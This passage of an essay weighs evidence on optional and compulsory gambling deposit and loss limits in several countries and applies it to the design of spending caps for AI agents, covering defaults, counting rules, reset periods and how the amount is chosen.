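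They then looked at 77 people who had set a new deposit limit. Average monthly deposits in this group fell from A$606 to A$265, but the median stayed at A$100 and a statistical test showed no consistent change. A few very large depositors probably account for the fall in the average. Across the whole sample, people who took up a deposit limit tended to deposit more afterwards. All these figures rely on people's memories of four weeks' betting, so they are weak evidence either way.

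Of the 77 respondents, 96% said deposit limits helped them manage their betting. Surveys of this kind often find that users like limits, and the users may well be right about their own case. But when deposits don't change, users' satisfaction is weak evidence that limits reduce spending.

### Do the people who need a limit set one?

People with serious gambling problems are more likely than others to set a deposit limit, but most don't. In Hing and colleagues' opening survey, 39.5% of them had one, compared with 18.4% of people with no gambling problems. In the bet365 trial, customers who set a limit had deposited an average of £983 in the previous 30 days, while those who didn't had deposited £264.

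In these samples, some people with serious gambling problems did set optional limits, contrary to the common worry that such limits attract only careful people who don't need them. But around 60% of the people with serious problems had no deposit limit, and the rest could raise theirs. Hing and colleagues cite an earlier Australian survey in which nearly 60% of bettors without a limit thought they could control their gambling without one. About 15% said they didn't want to limit their spending at all, and a better-worded message is unlikely to change their minds.

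### Two schemes that hardly anyone used

Governments have also built optional limits into gambling machines. Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of YourPlay*, assessed the Victorian scheme in its early years, when both the card and the limit were optional in hotels and clubs. The technology worked, and every venue had installed it by the launch date. Yet in 2017–18, gamblers used the card for only 0.01% of the money they staked on machines in hotels and clubs. Judging by similar schemes elsewhere, Whetton and colleagues thought 1% to 5% should have been achievable. They put the scheme's total cost from 2014–15 to 2018–19 at A$57.1 million.

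Gamblers' reluctance was only part of the reason. Researchers posing as customers visited venues 157 times and tried to sign up. They got a working card with the limit they had asked for on 24 visits, and left without a working YourPlay card on 119. On ten visits, staff discouraged them from joining. The law required venues to offer YourPlay to anyone joining a loyalty scheme, but staff did so on only 31% of visits. YourPlay is therefore a poor guide to how many gamblers would use a well-run optional scheme, but it does show the risk of leaving sign-up to businesses that earn money from gambling.

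At the Melbourne casino, many gamblers set limits because they had to do so to play some machines in "unrestricted" mode, which removed the usual caps on bet size and game speed. This mode required a YourPlay card with a limit on time or money, but the limit could be any amount. Across all cardholders with a daily loss limit, most of them casino customers, the median limit was A$50,000 and the most common was A$1 million. Gamblers could therefore meet the requirement with a limit of A$1 million and play without protections that might have helped them.

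From April 2012, the Canadian province of Nova Scotia required anyone using its video lottery terminals (gambling machines in bars and similar places) to have a My-Play card. The card let players see what they had spent and, if they chose, set limits on money and time. In August 2014 the government announced it would scrap the system. According to the Government of Nova Scotia's *Government to Remove My-Play System from VLTs* (2014), My-Play had not reduced gambling by people with addictions, and players didn't use its main features in the vast majority of sessions.

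Stop Predatory Gambling's *VLT cards that track gambling habits abandoned in Nova Scotia* (2014) puts the scheme's cost at C$19.5 million and quotes the minister responsible, Andrew Younger, as saying that 99.9% of players were not using the card's features. Younger was defending the decision to close the scheme, so the exact figure deserves some caution. In a review of limit-setting schemes, Delfabbro and King put use at 1% for what appears to be the same system. Making people carry the card did not lead them to set limits. Some players also got round the tracking. Younger said that many gamblers used more than one card in a single session, according to CTV News' *N.S. government to scrap VLT tracking system*, and The Coast's *Liberals remove VLT tracking system* notes that nothing stopped a person from signing up for several.

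Delfabbro and King add that gambling revenue rose by $10 million after the system's removal. If that figure refers to My-Play, the compulsory card may have reduced gambling a little by being a nuisance, even though almost nobody used it to set a limit. But revenue can rise for other reasons, and one before-and-after figure can't show whether removing the card caused the increase.

### Britain's default that has no amount

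Since 31 October 2025, online gambling companies in Britain have had to make setting a limit the default choice. The full text of this rule, RTS 12E, is in the Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards*. Customers who don't want a limit must confirm this before they can deposit or gamble, which they can do just by ticking a box or dismissing a message. At least once a year, companies must also ask existing customers who have no limit to reconsider.

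British gambling companies must make customers answer a question about setting a limit, but they may not fill in or suggest an amount. *Changes to customer-led tools* (Williams, 2025), written for the Gambling Commission, explains that customers might otherwise accept a limit that isn't right for them. Calling this rule a "default" can mislead, because staff enrolled in a pension by default get one without doing anything, whereas a gambler who does nothing has only an unfinished form.

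No evaluation of RTS 12E seems to have been published yet. The closest evidence comes from the Åland group that saw the question at registration, where 45% set a limit and losses didn't measurably change. Since May 2019, Australia has required online bettors to set a deposit limit or opt out. In Hing and colleagues' two surveys of regular bettors there, 41% and 32% had a limit, though the samples were not representative. Years before the British rule began, Bet365 told the Behavioural Insights Team that about half of its new customers already set limits. RTS 12E may therefore add fewer limits than it would if no customers had been setting them already, and a large fall in losses would be surprising.

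Some researchers who promote optional limits see them as a stopgap. Heirene and Wohl (2025) write in an editorial that people in the field must encourage optional tools until compulsory limits are widely used.

### Default settings for AI agents

Caps on agents' spending are also mostly optional, and the defaults vary by product. In 2025, a budget on Google Cloud, Google's cloud-computing service, sent alerts by default but did not stop the spending. OpenAI's software kit for building agents had a default limit, but it counted turns (rounds of calling the model) rather than money, and ended a run after ten unless the developer changed the number. Ten turns can cost almost nothing or a good deal, depending on how much text the agent sends each time. Both companies may have changed these settings since. On the AWS payment service, the developer chooses the amount of the cap.

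Open-source projects are less consistent, and Khan's catalogue includes some with no cap and some whose budget setting didn't work. A broken setting is arguably worse than none, because a principal who has set a limit may reasonably believe that it will work.

No one seems to have published figures on how many agent users set a spending cap when it is optional. The gambling evidence suggests that only a minority will unless the product prompts them. Users have one less reason than gamblers to refuse a cap, since few want their agent to keep spending. But the most common reason in the Australian survey was confidence in one's own control, and that applies at least as well to people using agents. Gamblers know that they are gambling, while someone who starts an agent on a ten-minute job has no reason to expect a retry loop.

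It also matters when people are asked to set a limit. In the Åland trial, moving the question from just after the first deposit to the registration form doubled the share of people who set one. An agent product could easily ask for a cap during set-up, before the first paid request. A setting on a billing page, which many people will open only after an unpleasant bill, is closer to Paf's "Safe gaming tools" tab.

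### What an optional cap can achieve

Once a principal has set a cap outside the agent's control, the cap should hold much better than a gambler's limit, because the agent can't raise it or click past it. The principal can still raise it, and may do so carelessly.

The two kinds of limit also serve somewhat different purposes. A gambling limit is meant to reduce people's ordinary losses, while an agent's cap is mainly meant to limit spending on the rare occasions when something goes wrong, which it can do without changing the average bill. The Åland result is therefore not a reason to avoid setting a cap on one's own agent. A working cap of $50 would have cut short the Claude Code loop in Khan's catalogue, whatever other users had chosen.

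It is, however, a good argument against relying on optional caps to protect every user. A cap that is off by default helps only the customers who think of the risk. Those who don't are left unprotected, and they will probably be the most surprised by the bill.

A better arrangement would be a preset cap that the principal can change. The Gambling Commission avoids suggesting amounts because they might steer people towards the wrong limit. With agents, that risk seems smaller than the risk of having no cap. A preset cap that is too low will interrupt some jobs, but the principal finds out at once and can raise it. Without a cap, the principal gets no warning until the money is gone.

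Forcing principals to set a spending limit before the agent will start is less promising. Some would choose carefully, but others would do what the Melbourne casino's customers did and enter a limit too high ever to take effect, especially if they had a deadline.

A company that tests its caps by comparing customers who have one with customers who don't may get a misleading result. The customers with caps may well spend more, because heavy users and people who have already had an unexpectedly large bill are the most likely to set one. The company could instead assign new customers at random, as Paf did, for example to a cap that starts switched on or one that starts switched off, and then compare the largest bills in each group as well as the average.

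## Compulsory limits: what happens when everyone has one

Most studies of optional limits compare people who wanted a limit with people who didn't, which undermines their results. When every customer has a limit, researchers can instead compare spending before and after the rule took effect, although other things that affect spending may have changed at the same time.

Some compulsory rules are much stricter than others. Marionneau and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 European countries in their review set maximum amounts by law. Elsewhere, companies and their customers decide the amount. Most of the useful evidence comes from countries with a legal maximum, especially the Netherlands.

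### The Dutch rules of October 2024

*Measurement of effects on online gambling*, a study by the Dutch gambling regulator Kansspelautoriteit, covers the first eight months of rules that took effect on 1 October 2024. Under these rules, net deposits above €700 in a calendar month (€300 for young adults) count as a sign that a player can no longer afford to gamble. The gambling company should then normally block further deposits until the month ends, but it may lift the block for someone who can bear the losses. The threshold applies separately at each company. A second rule that began the same day required players to contact the company if they wanted a high deposit limit.

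Most of the regulator's figures come from a database in which licensed companies must store their customers' gambling records under pseudonyms.

| Measure | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with net deposits above the threshold | 9.7% | 2.2% (March 2025) |
| Average monthly loss per account | €116 | €81 |
| Accounts losing more than €1,000 a month | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Share of companies' revenue from those accounts | 74% | 21% |
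| Monthly searches for illegal sites | 765,000 | 941,000 |

Much of the change was immediate. The share of accounts above the threshold dropped to 3.8% in October 2024. By March 2025 it had fallen to 2.2%, after the regulator challenged companies in February over how they checked what customers could afford.

The rules mainly affected the few accounts with very large losses and had little effect on the share of accounts that lost less than €100 a month. Before the rules, accounts losing more than €1,000 a month provided 74% of revenue (stakes minus prizes), or roughly €86 of the €116 average loss. Afterwards they provided about €17 of the €81 average. Their contribution fell by €69, about twice the fall in the average, because the contribution from accounts with smaller losses rose by about €34.

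After October 2024, more accounts than before had monthly losses close to the thresholds of €300 and €700. A binding limit produces this pattern automatically, because people who would have lost €1,500 now stop at €700. But some people who used to lose €400 may also have started to treat €700 as a normal amount. The published figures can't separate these effects, because they give the distribution across all accounts and don't follow individual ones. The average loss fell so much that the reductions among people who stopped earlier must be far larger than any increases among people who spent up to the limit.

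Players' total losses at legal sites fell by less than the average loss per account. Revenue was 16% lower in May 2025 than in September 2024, while the average loss per account fell by 30%, because the number of active accounts grew by about 20%. The 16% is the better guide to how much less people lost at legal sites, but it compares two single months, and monthly revenue fluctuates.

### Other explanations for the Dutch fall

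The study has no control group of similar players who stayed under the old rules, so any other change in the Dutch market around the same time could have contributed to the fall.

The most obvious candidate is the gambling tax, which rose from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026). A higher tax might lead companies to cut bonuses or advertising, and their customers might then gamble less. The first rise can't easily explain a drop three months earlier, but it may have helped keep losses down in 2025.

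Something specific to the Netherlands, rather than a general decline in online gambling, seems to have kept revenue down. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026) puts licensed Dutch revenue at about €600 million in each half of 2025, with no growth between them. A commercial data supplier quoted there estimates that the licensed online market across the EU grew by 11% that year. This comparison can't separate the effect of the limits from that of the tax.

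The strongest reason to credit the limits is that losses cluster at €300 and €700, the exact amounts in the rule, which a tax rise wouldn't cause.

The main figures describe accounts rather than people, however. The average Dutch player had about 2.5 accounts, and the regulator cannot link them in its database. Someone who reaches €700 at one company can deposit another €700 at the next, and in the statistics this person looks like two moderate losers. Later data suggest that some players did spread their gambling over more accounts. Even so, SoloAzar's *Monitoring report spring 2026 market development remains stable* says that the average loss per player has fallen since the rules began. It was €117 a month at the start of 2025 and €124 at the end. (The resemblance to the earlier €116 per account is a coincidence.)

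Some gambling may also have moved to illegal sites. Google searches for the 100 most-searched illegal sites rose by 23% after the rules, which the regulator takes as a sign that the illegal market grew. But searches don't measure how much money people gamble, and they can be artificially inflated. When the same measure jumped in late 2025, the regulator traced the whole increase to three sites and suspected manipulation.

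The regulator also buys data from a research panel whose members let software record their browsing. In early 2025, 93% of the online gamblers on the panel visited only legal sites in a given month, which was not significantly lower than before the rules. But the panel includes only about 300 gamblers, and a small group of heavy players can account for a lot of money. The regulator estimates that in late 2025 legal sites had more than 90% of the players but only 53% of the money lost. It had no reliable estimate of legal sites' share of losses for the months just before and after October 2024, so we can't tell how much of the fall was displacement.

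### Norway's monthly ceiling

Norway has had a compulsory loss limit for much longer. In 2016 its state-owned gambling company, Norsk Tipping, began to require every player to choose a monthly loss limit of up to NOK 20,000 (about €1,700) across all its games. Online casino games have lower ceilings of NOK 4,000 a day and NOK 7,500 a month. Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen (2025), in *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior*, call the scheme the first of its kind in the world. In 2021 the government extended the requirement to Norsk Rikstoto, which has a monopoly on horse-race betting.

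Young adults have lower ceilings too. In 2023 Norsk Tipping set a maximum of NOK 2,000 a month for players under 20. From February 2025, it reduced the monthly maximum for players aged 20 and 21 to NOK 3,000, and for those aged 22 to 24 to NOK 5,000 (Norsk Tipping, 2025).

Most players never get near the general ceiling. They choose an average limit of NOK 3,600 a month, according to SBC News' *Norsk Tipping to lower loss limit on under 24 accounts*, and Norsk Tipping describes the maximum as a safety net for people who cannot limit themselves. Even the ceiling for the youngest players affects only a minority. Public Gaming's *Norsk Tipping lowers the loss limit for customers* reports that about 2,000 of the company's 30,000 customers under 20 lost more than NOK 2,000 in at least one month of the year before the change.

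There is less evidence from Norway than from the Netherlands on whether the ceiling reduced losses. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* describes a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers soon after the limit began. Four-fifths viewed it positively, and very few said they gambled elsewhere after reaching their limit, but the survey would have missed anyone who had left the company. The paper also cites Delfabbro and King, who suggested, based on Norway's experience, that compulsory limits may be the only effective kind, but warned that high-risk gamblers might move to less regulated sites.

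More recent figures show little sign of such a move. According to Focus Gaming News' *Norwegian regulator hails drop in participation in unlicensed offshore gambling*, 2.6% of Norwegian gamblers used unlicensed foreign companies in 2025, down from 3.8% in 2024. The regulator used these figures to defend the state monopoly, and they count people rather than money.

A ceiling on each person's losses also does not limit how many people gamble, so total losses can grow even if nobody exceeds the ceiling. Norsk Tipping's online casino grew from 200,000 players in 2020 to 400,000 in 2025, according to SBC News' *Norsk Tipping told to curb enthusiasm of its KongKasino brand* (2026). The regulator fears that more young people will develop gambling problems.

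Tørdal and colleagues had records of all 104,413 people who bet with Norsk Rikstoto in both 2021 and 2023. Of those whose limit in 2021 was between NOK 12,001 and NOK 20,000, 46% were rated as having a moderate or high risk of gambling problems at some point in 2023, compared with 2% of those with a limit of NOK 5,000 or less. This doesn't show that low limits protect people, because heavy gamblers tend to choose high ones. The algorithm that rates the risk also takes changes in limits into account.

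The study does show how much room the Norwegian ceiling leaves. People with limits of NOK 12,001 to NOK 20,000 lost an average of NOK 40,173 in 2023, or about NOK 3,350 a month. Limits of that size would have let each of them lose at least NOK 144,000 over the year. Some may have reached their limit in a bad month, but the typical member was far below it for most of the year.

### Finland's slot machines

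In September 2021 Finland's gambling monopoly, Veikkaus, extended its compulsory loss limits from online gambling to its slot machines in places such as supermarkets, petrol stations and arcades. In *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling*, Marionneau, Selin and colleagues (2024) analysed Veikkaus's weekly sales from January 2019 to July 2022. They set total revenue at the start of the period to 100 and estimated how many points it fell with each new restriction.

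The limits on slot machines were associated with a fall of 9.2 points. But a separate measure introduced eight months earlier, which required players to identify themselves at machines outside casinos, was associated with a fall of 9.3 points. Identification doesn't stop anyone from spending, but it may have put off people who found it a nuisance or wanted to stay anonymous. The estimate may also include declines that had other causes.

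There were several other possible causes. Veikkaus was removing 43% of its machines and closing arcades, and the pandemic shut the remaining machines for months at a time. In some districts, the last of these closures overlapped with the first month of the new limits. Slot machines were probably losing popularity anyway, and the statistical model only had variables for particular restrictions, so its estimates of their effects could have included part of a gradual decline. Marionneau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of any single measure.

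Finland's online limits are a slightly better test, because the government tightened one and later reversed the change. In spring 2020, with slot machines closed, online slot sales rose by about 20 points on their own index. The government worried that people would move online, so in May it cut the monthly loss limit on fast online games from €2,000 to €500. Sales then fell below their starting level, even before the machines reopened. In October the government restored the €2,000 limit, and sales of fast online games rose again. A general trend is unlikely to explain both changes. The test is imperfect, though, because the government also cut the daily limit in May and left it at the lower level, and a new round of machine closures began in late November.

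The study found no sign that spending on slot machines moved to Veikkaus's online games in the long term. Some of that spending may have gone to foreign sites, whose online casino revenue from Finland rose by an estimated €65 million between 2019 and 2021. For comparison, Finnish machines outside casinos took in nearly €700 million in 2019. Marionneau and colleagues conclude that any displacement abroad was relatively small.

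### Six countries compared

Researchers can also look for an effect by comparing countries with and without a maximum. Auer and Griffiths did this in *Differences in online gambling expenditure between players from Germany, Spain, Netherlands*, using data from 926,086 people who gambled on 15 websites in October 2025.

| Country | Maximum monthly deposit | Average loss | Median loss | Share of stakes from the top fifth of players |
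|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | €700 per company (€300 for young adults) | €64 | €30 | 79% |
| Germany | €1,000 across all companies | €73 | €15 | 86% |
| Great Britain | None | €117 | €28 | 88% |
| Spain | None | €128 | €18 | 91% |
| Canada (Ontario) | None | €221 | €30 | 94% |
| United States | None | Not comparable | Not comparable | 95% |

A few enormous wins, one of over €11 million, distort the American losses, so they are not comparable with the rest. Elsewhere, the average loss is lowest in the two countries with a maximum deposit. But the median loss is as high in the Netherlands as in Ontario, and slightly higher than in Britain. This fits the Dutch before-and-after study, in which the rules reduced very large losses but hardly changed small ones.

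The comparison is still weak evidence that maximum deposits caused the difference. Germany also limits each slot-machine bet to €1 and requires a pause between spins, and most of its licensed sites can offer only slots. The countries also differ in incomes, the games on offer and how strictly regulators enforce the rules.

The players aren't a random sample either, which affects the ranking. Auer and Griffiths acknowledge that the Spanish regulator puts the average loss at €58, less than half their figure. With the regulator's figure, Spain would have the lowest average loss in the table despite having no maximum.

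Auer works for neccton, a company in the gambling industry, and both authors advise gambling companies on social responsibility. But most of the industry would be unlikely to want to promote their conclusion that stricter regulation goes with lower spending. The bigger problem is that the data are commercially sensitive and not public, so outsiders can't check how typical these 15 websites are.

### Less spending and less harm

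Researchers at the Institute for Interdisciplinary Addiction and Drug Research (ISD) in Hamburg and the University of Bremen reviewed 42 studies of measures to protect online gamblers in 2026. According to ISD's *Update 2025*, the risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in a study distorted its results, was low in ten studies, moderate in 25 and high in seven. These ratings also cover studies of self-exclusion, pop-up messages and other measures, so they don't show how good the evidence on limits alone is.

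The review concludes that limits can effectively counter the risk of addiction and that they should be financial and compulsory, but it does not recommend an amount. University of Bremen's *Online Gambling* (2026), a press release about the review, says that the design of limits should draw on theory and further research. The review of limits in 30 European countries also favours compulsory limits, but the two conclusions aren't fully independent because Tobias Hayer worked on both reviews.

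The evidence that compulsory limits reduce spending with licensed companies is fairly strong. Each study has serious gaps, but the Dutch bunching and the Finnish reversal would be hard to explain if limits had no effect. The evidence that limits reduce harm is much weaker, mainly because few studies have measured harm.

Tørdal and colleagues report that population surveys in Norway found fewer gambling problems in 2022 than in 2019. But Norsk Tipping's ceiling had been in place for three years by 2019, and the pandemic came between the two surveys.

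Since 2022 the Swedish state-owned company Svenska Spel has capped deposits by 18- and 19-year-olds at SEK 1,000 (about €88) a month. The company estimates that the share of this group whose gambling was potentially harmful fell from 9% to 3%, as Marionneau and colleagues report in their European review. If the company judged harm partly by how much people spent, the cap would automatically account for some of that fall.

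In late 2025 the number of people in the Netherlands who had voluntarily barred themselves from gambling was still rising by about 2,000 a month. That could mean that more people were in trouble, or that more of those in trouble were getting help.

Someone who loses €700 in a month instead of €2,000 is better off, provided the other €1,300 doesn't go to an illegal site, but €700 can still be a month's rent. If low-risk and moderate-risk gamblers bear most of the total harm, as the Australian estimate suggests, a ceiling that affects only the people who lose the most will leave much of the harm in place. There is also little long-term evidence, and nobody seems to have run the randomised trial of compulsory limits that Ivanova and colleagues called for.

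### Who could require caps for AI agents

The weak evidence on harm matters less for agents. In gambling, lower spending is only a proxy for reducing the harms regulators care about, such as debt, distress and family conflict. When an agent runs up charges that its principal never wanted, the bill is most of the harm, and a cap limits it directly. The Dutch results also suggest that a fairly high compulsory cap would lead to fewer very large bills but change the typical bill little.

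No law in force in 2026 appears to require a spending cap on AI agents, so for now compulsory caps depend on private rules. Governments regulate payments, but requiring a customer to authorise a payment does not limit what an agent can spend over a month.

Employers are in the best position to set such rules. Without any new law, a company can require every agent its staff use to run on company accounts, each with a cap. It can also set different amounts for different jobs. In this it is a little like Norsk Tipping, which can apply a single limit across all its games because it runs them all. But the company's rule covers only the accounts it controls. If a cap gets in the way, an employee may switch to a personal subscription or card, much as a gambler may turn to a foreign site. The rule also doesn't protect people who use agents at home.

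Payment networks such as Visa and Mastercard could also protect those people by refusing to issue an agent a card or token without a maximum amount and an expiry date. The Agent Payments Protocol already has a place for such terms in its signed mandates. This requirement would work well for purchases because the network could check the limit before each payment, whichever seller the agent chose.

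A card network's rule would work less well for usage charges. A model provider may bill the customer's ordinary card once a month, after the agent has used the computing time. If the network declines that payment, the customer may still owe the money. Stablecoin payments would also bypass the rule. So model and cloud providers would need their own caps, applied as charges build up.

A regulator could require both payment companies and model providers to apply caps, but should be wary of copying the Dutch rules. A €700 threshold makes some sense for gambling because few people can comfortably lose more than that every month. The same amount spent by an agent could be trivial for a software company but disastrous for a student, so a single maximum would either obstruct ordinary business or be too high to protect individuals.

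For consumers, a better rule would make a preset cap compulsory but let customers change the amount. This would be weaker than the Dutch rule, because careless customers could still choose a very high figure. But since customers want most of what their agents buy, they need more freedom to raise the cap than gamblers do. For businesses, it may be enough to require every provider to offer a cap that actually stops spending.

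The Dutch database would be worth copying first. The regulator could show what happened to very large losses because every licensed company had to keep comparable records from before and after the change. Nobody seems to have such records for agents. If providers had to report how their customers' monthly bills are distributed and how often caps stop an agent, a regulator could use the reports to judge whether runaway bills are common enough to justify a compulsory cap and, later, whether the cap had worked.

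## Choosing what a cap counts, its period and its size

To fully specify a $200 cap, the principal needs to decide which payments count towards it and how often it resets. The principal also needs a reason for choosing that amount. British gambling regulators recently had to settle the first two points because companies were using the same name for different limits.

### Gross, net, loss and stake limits

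Since 30 September 2026, a technical standard called RTS 12B has required every online gambling company in Britain to offer a gross deposit limit, and to call only that limit a "deposit limit". Companies may also offer three other kinds of limit, which the Gambling Commission defines in its guidance.

Suppose someone pays £100 into an account and bets all of it. The bets return £80. The person bets that too, gets £60 back and withdraws it.

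| Kind of limit | What it counts | Total for the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Gross deposit limit | Money paid in | £100 |
| Net deposit limit | Money paid in, minus withdrawals | £40 |
| Loss limit | Stakes, minus winnings and returns | £40 |
| Stake limit | All stakes | £180 |

The net deposit equals the loss here only because the person withdrew the remaining £60. If they had left it in the account, the net deposit would have been £100 and the loss still £40.

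The Commission acted after customers complained that companies were subtracting withdrawals from deposits without making this clear. In an example from Focus Gaming News' *British Gambling Commission opens new consultation amid confusion over deposit limits*, a customer reaches a weekly limit of £20, withdraws £10 and can then deposit another £10, bringing total deposits to £30.

Respondents to the Gambling Commission's consultation disagreed about whether gross or net limits were better. Some found gross limits easier to understand and suspected that net limits were a way for companies to win back customers' winnings. Others said that net limits were closer to what a customer had actually lost, and warned that a gross limit might discourage people from withdrawing money, since they couldn't put it back until the next period. The Commission dropped its plan to make gross limits the default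 because it lacked evidence, and now requires only that companies display them as prominently as the other kinds. The British standard is therefore a good source of definitions but doesn't show which kind of limit works best.

For agents, refunds are the equivalent of gamblers' withdrawals. Suppose an agent with a $200 cap buys a $150 monitor, returns it for a full refund because it is the wrong model, and tries to buy the right one for the same price. A gross cap blocks the second purchase because it would bring total purchases to $300, but a net cap allows it because the refund brought the count back to zero.

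A net cap is usually better for ordinary shopping. The principal in this example is never more than $150 out of pocket, and a gross cap would leave them with no monitor. But the software should subtract a refund only when the money arrives. If it subtracts the refund as soon as the seller promises it, the agent can tie up $300 of the principal's money under a $200 cap, and the seller may pay late or offer store credit instead.

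A net cap is also slow to stop an agent that keeps buying and returning things. If the seller keeps $10 of each $150 payment as a restocking fee, the agent can make six purchases before the cap blocks a seventh. If the last item is also returned, the total cost is $60, but someone has to handle six returns. A principal can add a gross cap of, say, $600, which would stop the agent after four purchases.

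Unsold stock complicates a loss limit for an agent that runs a shop. An agent that buys $500 of stock on Monday appears to have lost $500 until the stock sells, although the stock may be worth what the agent paid. The owner could value the stock at cost and count only what the agent loses on sales, waste and giveaways. A second cap on total purchases, the equivalent of a stake limit, would keep the agent from buying too much stock.

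Usage charges are rarely refunded, so whether a cap counts gross or net spending matters less for them than whether it counts money or tokens. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) tested a programming language that lets an agent decide which parts of its history to keep. GPT-5.4 used about a quarter as many tokens with it as with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, but the saving in money was smaller. With more reasoning effort, the model used about a third fewer tokens in total yet cost more, because it read much less text but wrote more. Under a cap counted in tokens, this more expensive setting would have used up less of the limit.

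A principal should also check how much of the agent's spending a cap covers. Under the British guidance, companies should not let customers think that a limit on one game applies to others. Similarly, a cap on model usage doesn't restrict purchases, and a cap on either doesn't cover a second account unless someone has linked the accounts.

### Fixed and rolling periods

British gambling companies must offer deposit limits over 24 hours, seven days and one month. A fixed period begins and ends at set times, and the count then resets to zero. A rolling period, such as the last 24 hours, always ends at the present moment.

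The Gambling Commission's *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026) requires fixed periods for gross deposit limits because rolling periods confuse people, but it lets companies use fixed or rolling periods for other limits. A customer who sets a rolling seven-day limit at 3:30 on a Wednesday afternoon might have to remember every deposit since 3:30 the Wednesday before. According to Wiggin's *Commission extends implementation of new deposit limits*, some companies also took "rolling" to mean a period that resets according to when the customer set the limit, while others took it to mean a period that restarts when the customer returns to gambling after a break.

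Software can easily record when each payment took place, so the case for fixed periods is much weaker for agents. Fixed periods also allow up to twice the cap to be spent in a short time around a reset, a flaw that matters more for agents than for people. Suppose an agent has a cap of $200 per calendar day, and a fault makes it spend $50 a minute from 11:56 pm. By midnight it has spent $200. The count then resets, and by 12:04 am the agent has spent another $200, making $400 in eight minutes without breaking the cap on either day.

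A gambler can also exploit a reset, but only if they are awake and still want to gamble. A retry loop running at midnight will do so without anyone intending it. With a rolling 24-hour cap, the same agent would stop at midnight and could spend nothing until 11:56 the next evening, when its first payments began to drop out of the count.

The drawbacks of a rolling cap are that the software has to store the time of every payment and the total won't match a monthly invoice. If a product offers only fixed periods, a principal can halve the daily cap, because any 24 hours touch at most two calendar days. A cap of $100 per day therefore can't let through more than $200 in any 24 hours. The principal may also be able to move the reset to a time when someone is at work. Williams notes that British gambling companies may either use one reset time for everyone or base it on when each customer set the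 limit.

Some schemes also carry unused money forward. At Norsk Rikstoto, the Norwegian horse-race betting company, any unused part of a customer's loss limit moves to the next 30 days, for up to three months. Tørdal and colleagues found about 260 customers whose limits exceeded the supposed maximum of NOK 20,000, partly because of this rule and partly because customers could add past winnings to their limits. Carrying money forward may suit a person who bets occasionally. But it is a bad idea for a cap meant to stop faults, because an agent with a limit of $200 a day that spends nothing from Friday to Sunday could spend $800 on Monday.

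A cap's period determines which faults it catches. A daily cap of $200 would not have stopped the Claude Code loop that cost a user $235 in four days, because the loop spent about $59 a day. A weekly cap of $150 would have stopped it on the third day. But a weekly cap alone would let a fast loop spend the whole week's money in a few minutes, so it makes sense to combine caps with short and long periods.

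RTS 12B requires companies to apply the most restrictive limit when a customer sets several. In the standard's example, a customer with limits of £10 a day and £100 a week can deposit at most £10 a day, or £70 a week. The Commission first proposed that the "lowest" limit should apply, but respondents pointed out that £10 a day is a lower number than £50 a week yet allows more over seven days.

Software can check each payment against all the caps and refuse any payment that would break one, so it doesn't have to work out which cap is the strictest. With caps of $50 an hour, $200 a day and $1,000 a month, an agent stuck in a loop of rapid payments can spend only $50 in the first hour. If nobody fixes the loop, the agent reaches the daily cap in the fourth hour and the monthly cap on the fifth day.

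A cap on a single task needs no period, which avoids the midnight problem. But an agent that starts 40 tasks gets 40 caps, so a principal who uses task caps also needs a cap on total spending over time.

### How companies and customers choose the amount

A limit can be set so high that it rarely stops anyone. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) followed 47,000 people who joined the sports-betting company bwin in February 2005. By default, bwin refused deposits above €1,000 in 24 hours or €5,000 in 30 days. Winnings raised these limits automatically, and customers who could prove they were unusually well off could get higher ones. Over two years, only 160 customers (0.3%) tried to deposit more than their limit.

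For the other customers, Broda and colleagues worked out the most that each had ever deposited in a day and in 30 days.

| Most ever deposited | Median customer | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | bwin's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 24 hours | €40 | €250 | €500 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| In 30 days | €50 | €500 | €1,050 | €3,768 | €5,000 |

The monthly limit was therefore 100 times what the median customer deposited in their heaviest month. The 0.3% figure is approximate for bwin's own limits. The company introduced them about eight months after these customers joined, when many had already stopped depositing. Among those who made deposits afterwards, 0.6% exceeded a limit. But some of the 160 may have reached a lower limit they had set themselves, which the records don't distinguish from the company's.

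Having a deposit refused seems to have changed little for these 160 people. Half had at least six refusals, one had 267, and only five stopped depositing. Their average pre-match bet on results rose from €21 to €44 after the first refusal, although the median rose only from €7 to €9. The refusals may not have caused the increase, because people whose stakes are already rising are more likely to reach a limit, and there was no comparison group.

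When customers set their own limit, the design of the page affects the amount they choose. Bet365's customers used to pick a limit from a menu that included very large sums. Before its trial of commitment devices, the Behavioural Insights Team invited 45,000 customers without a limit to set one. Some saw the usual menu, some a menu with lower amounts, and some an empty box. The team estimates that, compared with the usual menu, daily limits were 45% lower with the menu of lower amounts and 46% lower with the empty box.

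It is less clear whether these lower limits reduced spending. Among customers who set a limit, average deposits over the next 30 days were £446 with the usual menu, £426 with the lower amounts and £361 with the empty box. With only 1,731 people setting a limit, these differences could easily be chance. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that in the later trial, people who wrote advice or gave a reason also chose lower limits, about £2,440 on average compared with £3,021, but deposits didn't differ between the groups. Many of these limits were probably far above what people would have deposited anyway.

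Dutch researchers have found a similar problem where limits are compulsory. Dijksterhuis & Van Baaren's *Gedragsinzichten bij het instellen van speellimieten* concludes that customers often set limits too high for them to prevent problem gambling, and that the design of gambling sites tends to push the amounts up. Vixio's *Dutch Regulator Continues To Address Duty Of Care Concerns In Latest Study* (2022) reports that a review for the Dutch regulator also favoured an empty box over a menu of amounts.

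A low suggested amount may work better still. The Behavioural Insights Team asked 2,114 British adults to set a limit in an online experiment. Those who saw £50 already filled in chose an average of £62, or £57 if changing the amount took an extra step. Those given an empty box chose an average of £80. No one was gambling real money, so real customers might be more likely to change the £50.

If principals respond in the same way, a menu of caps from $100 to $10,000 would lead many of them to choose a higher cap than they need. It would be better for the product to suggest an amount based on what the customer's earlier jobs cost.

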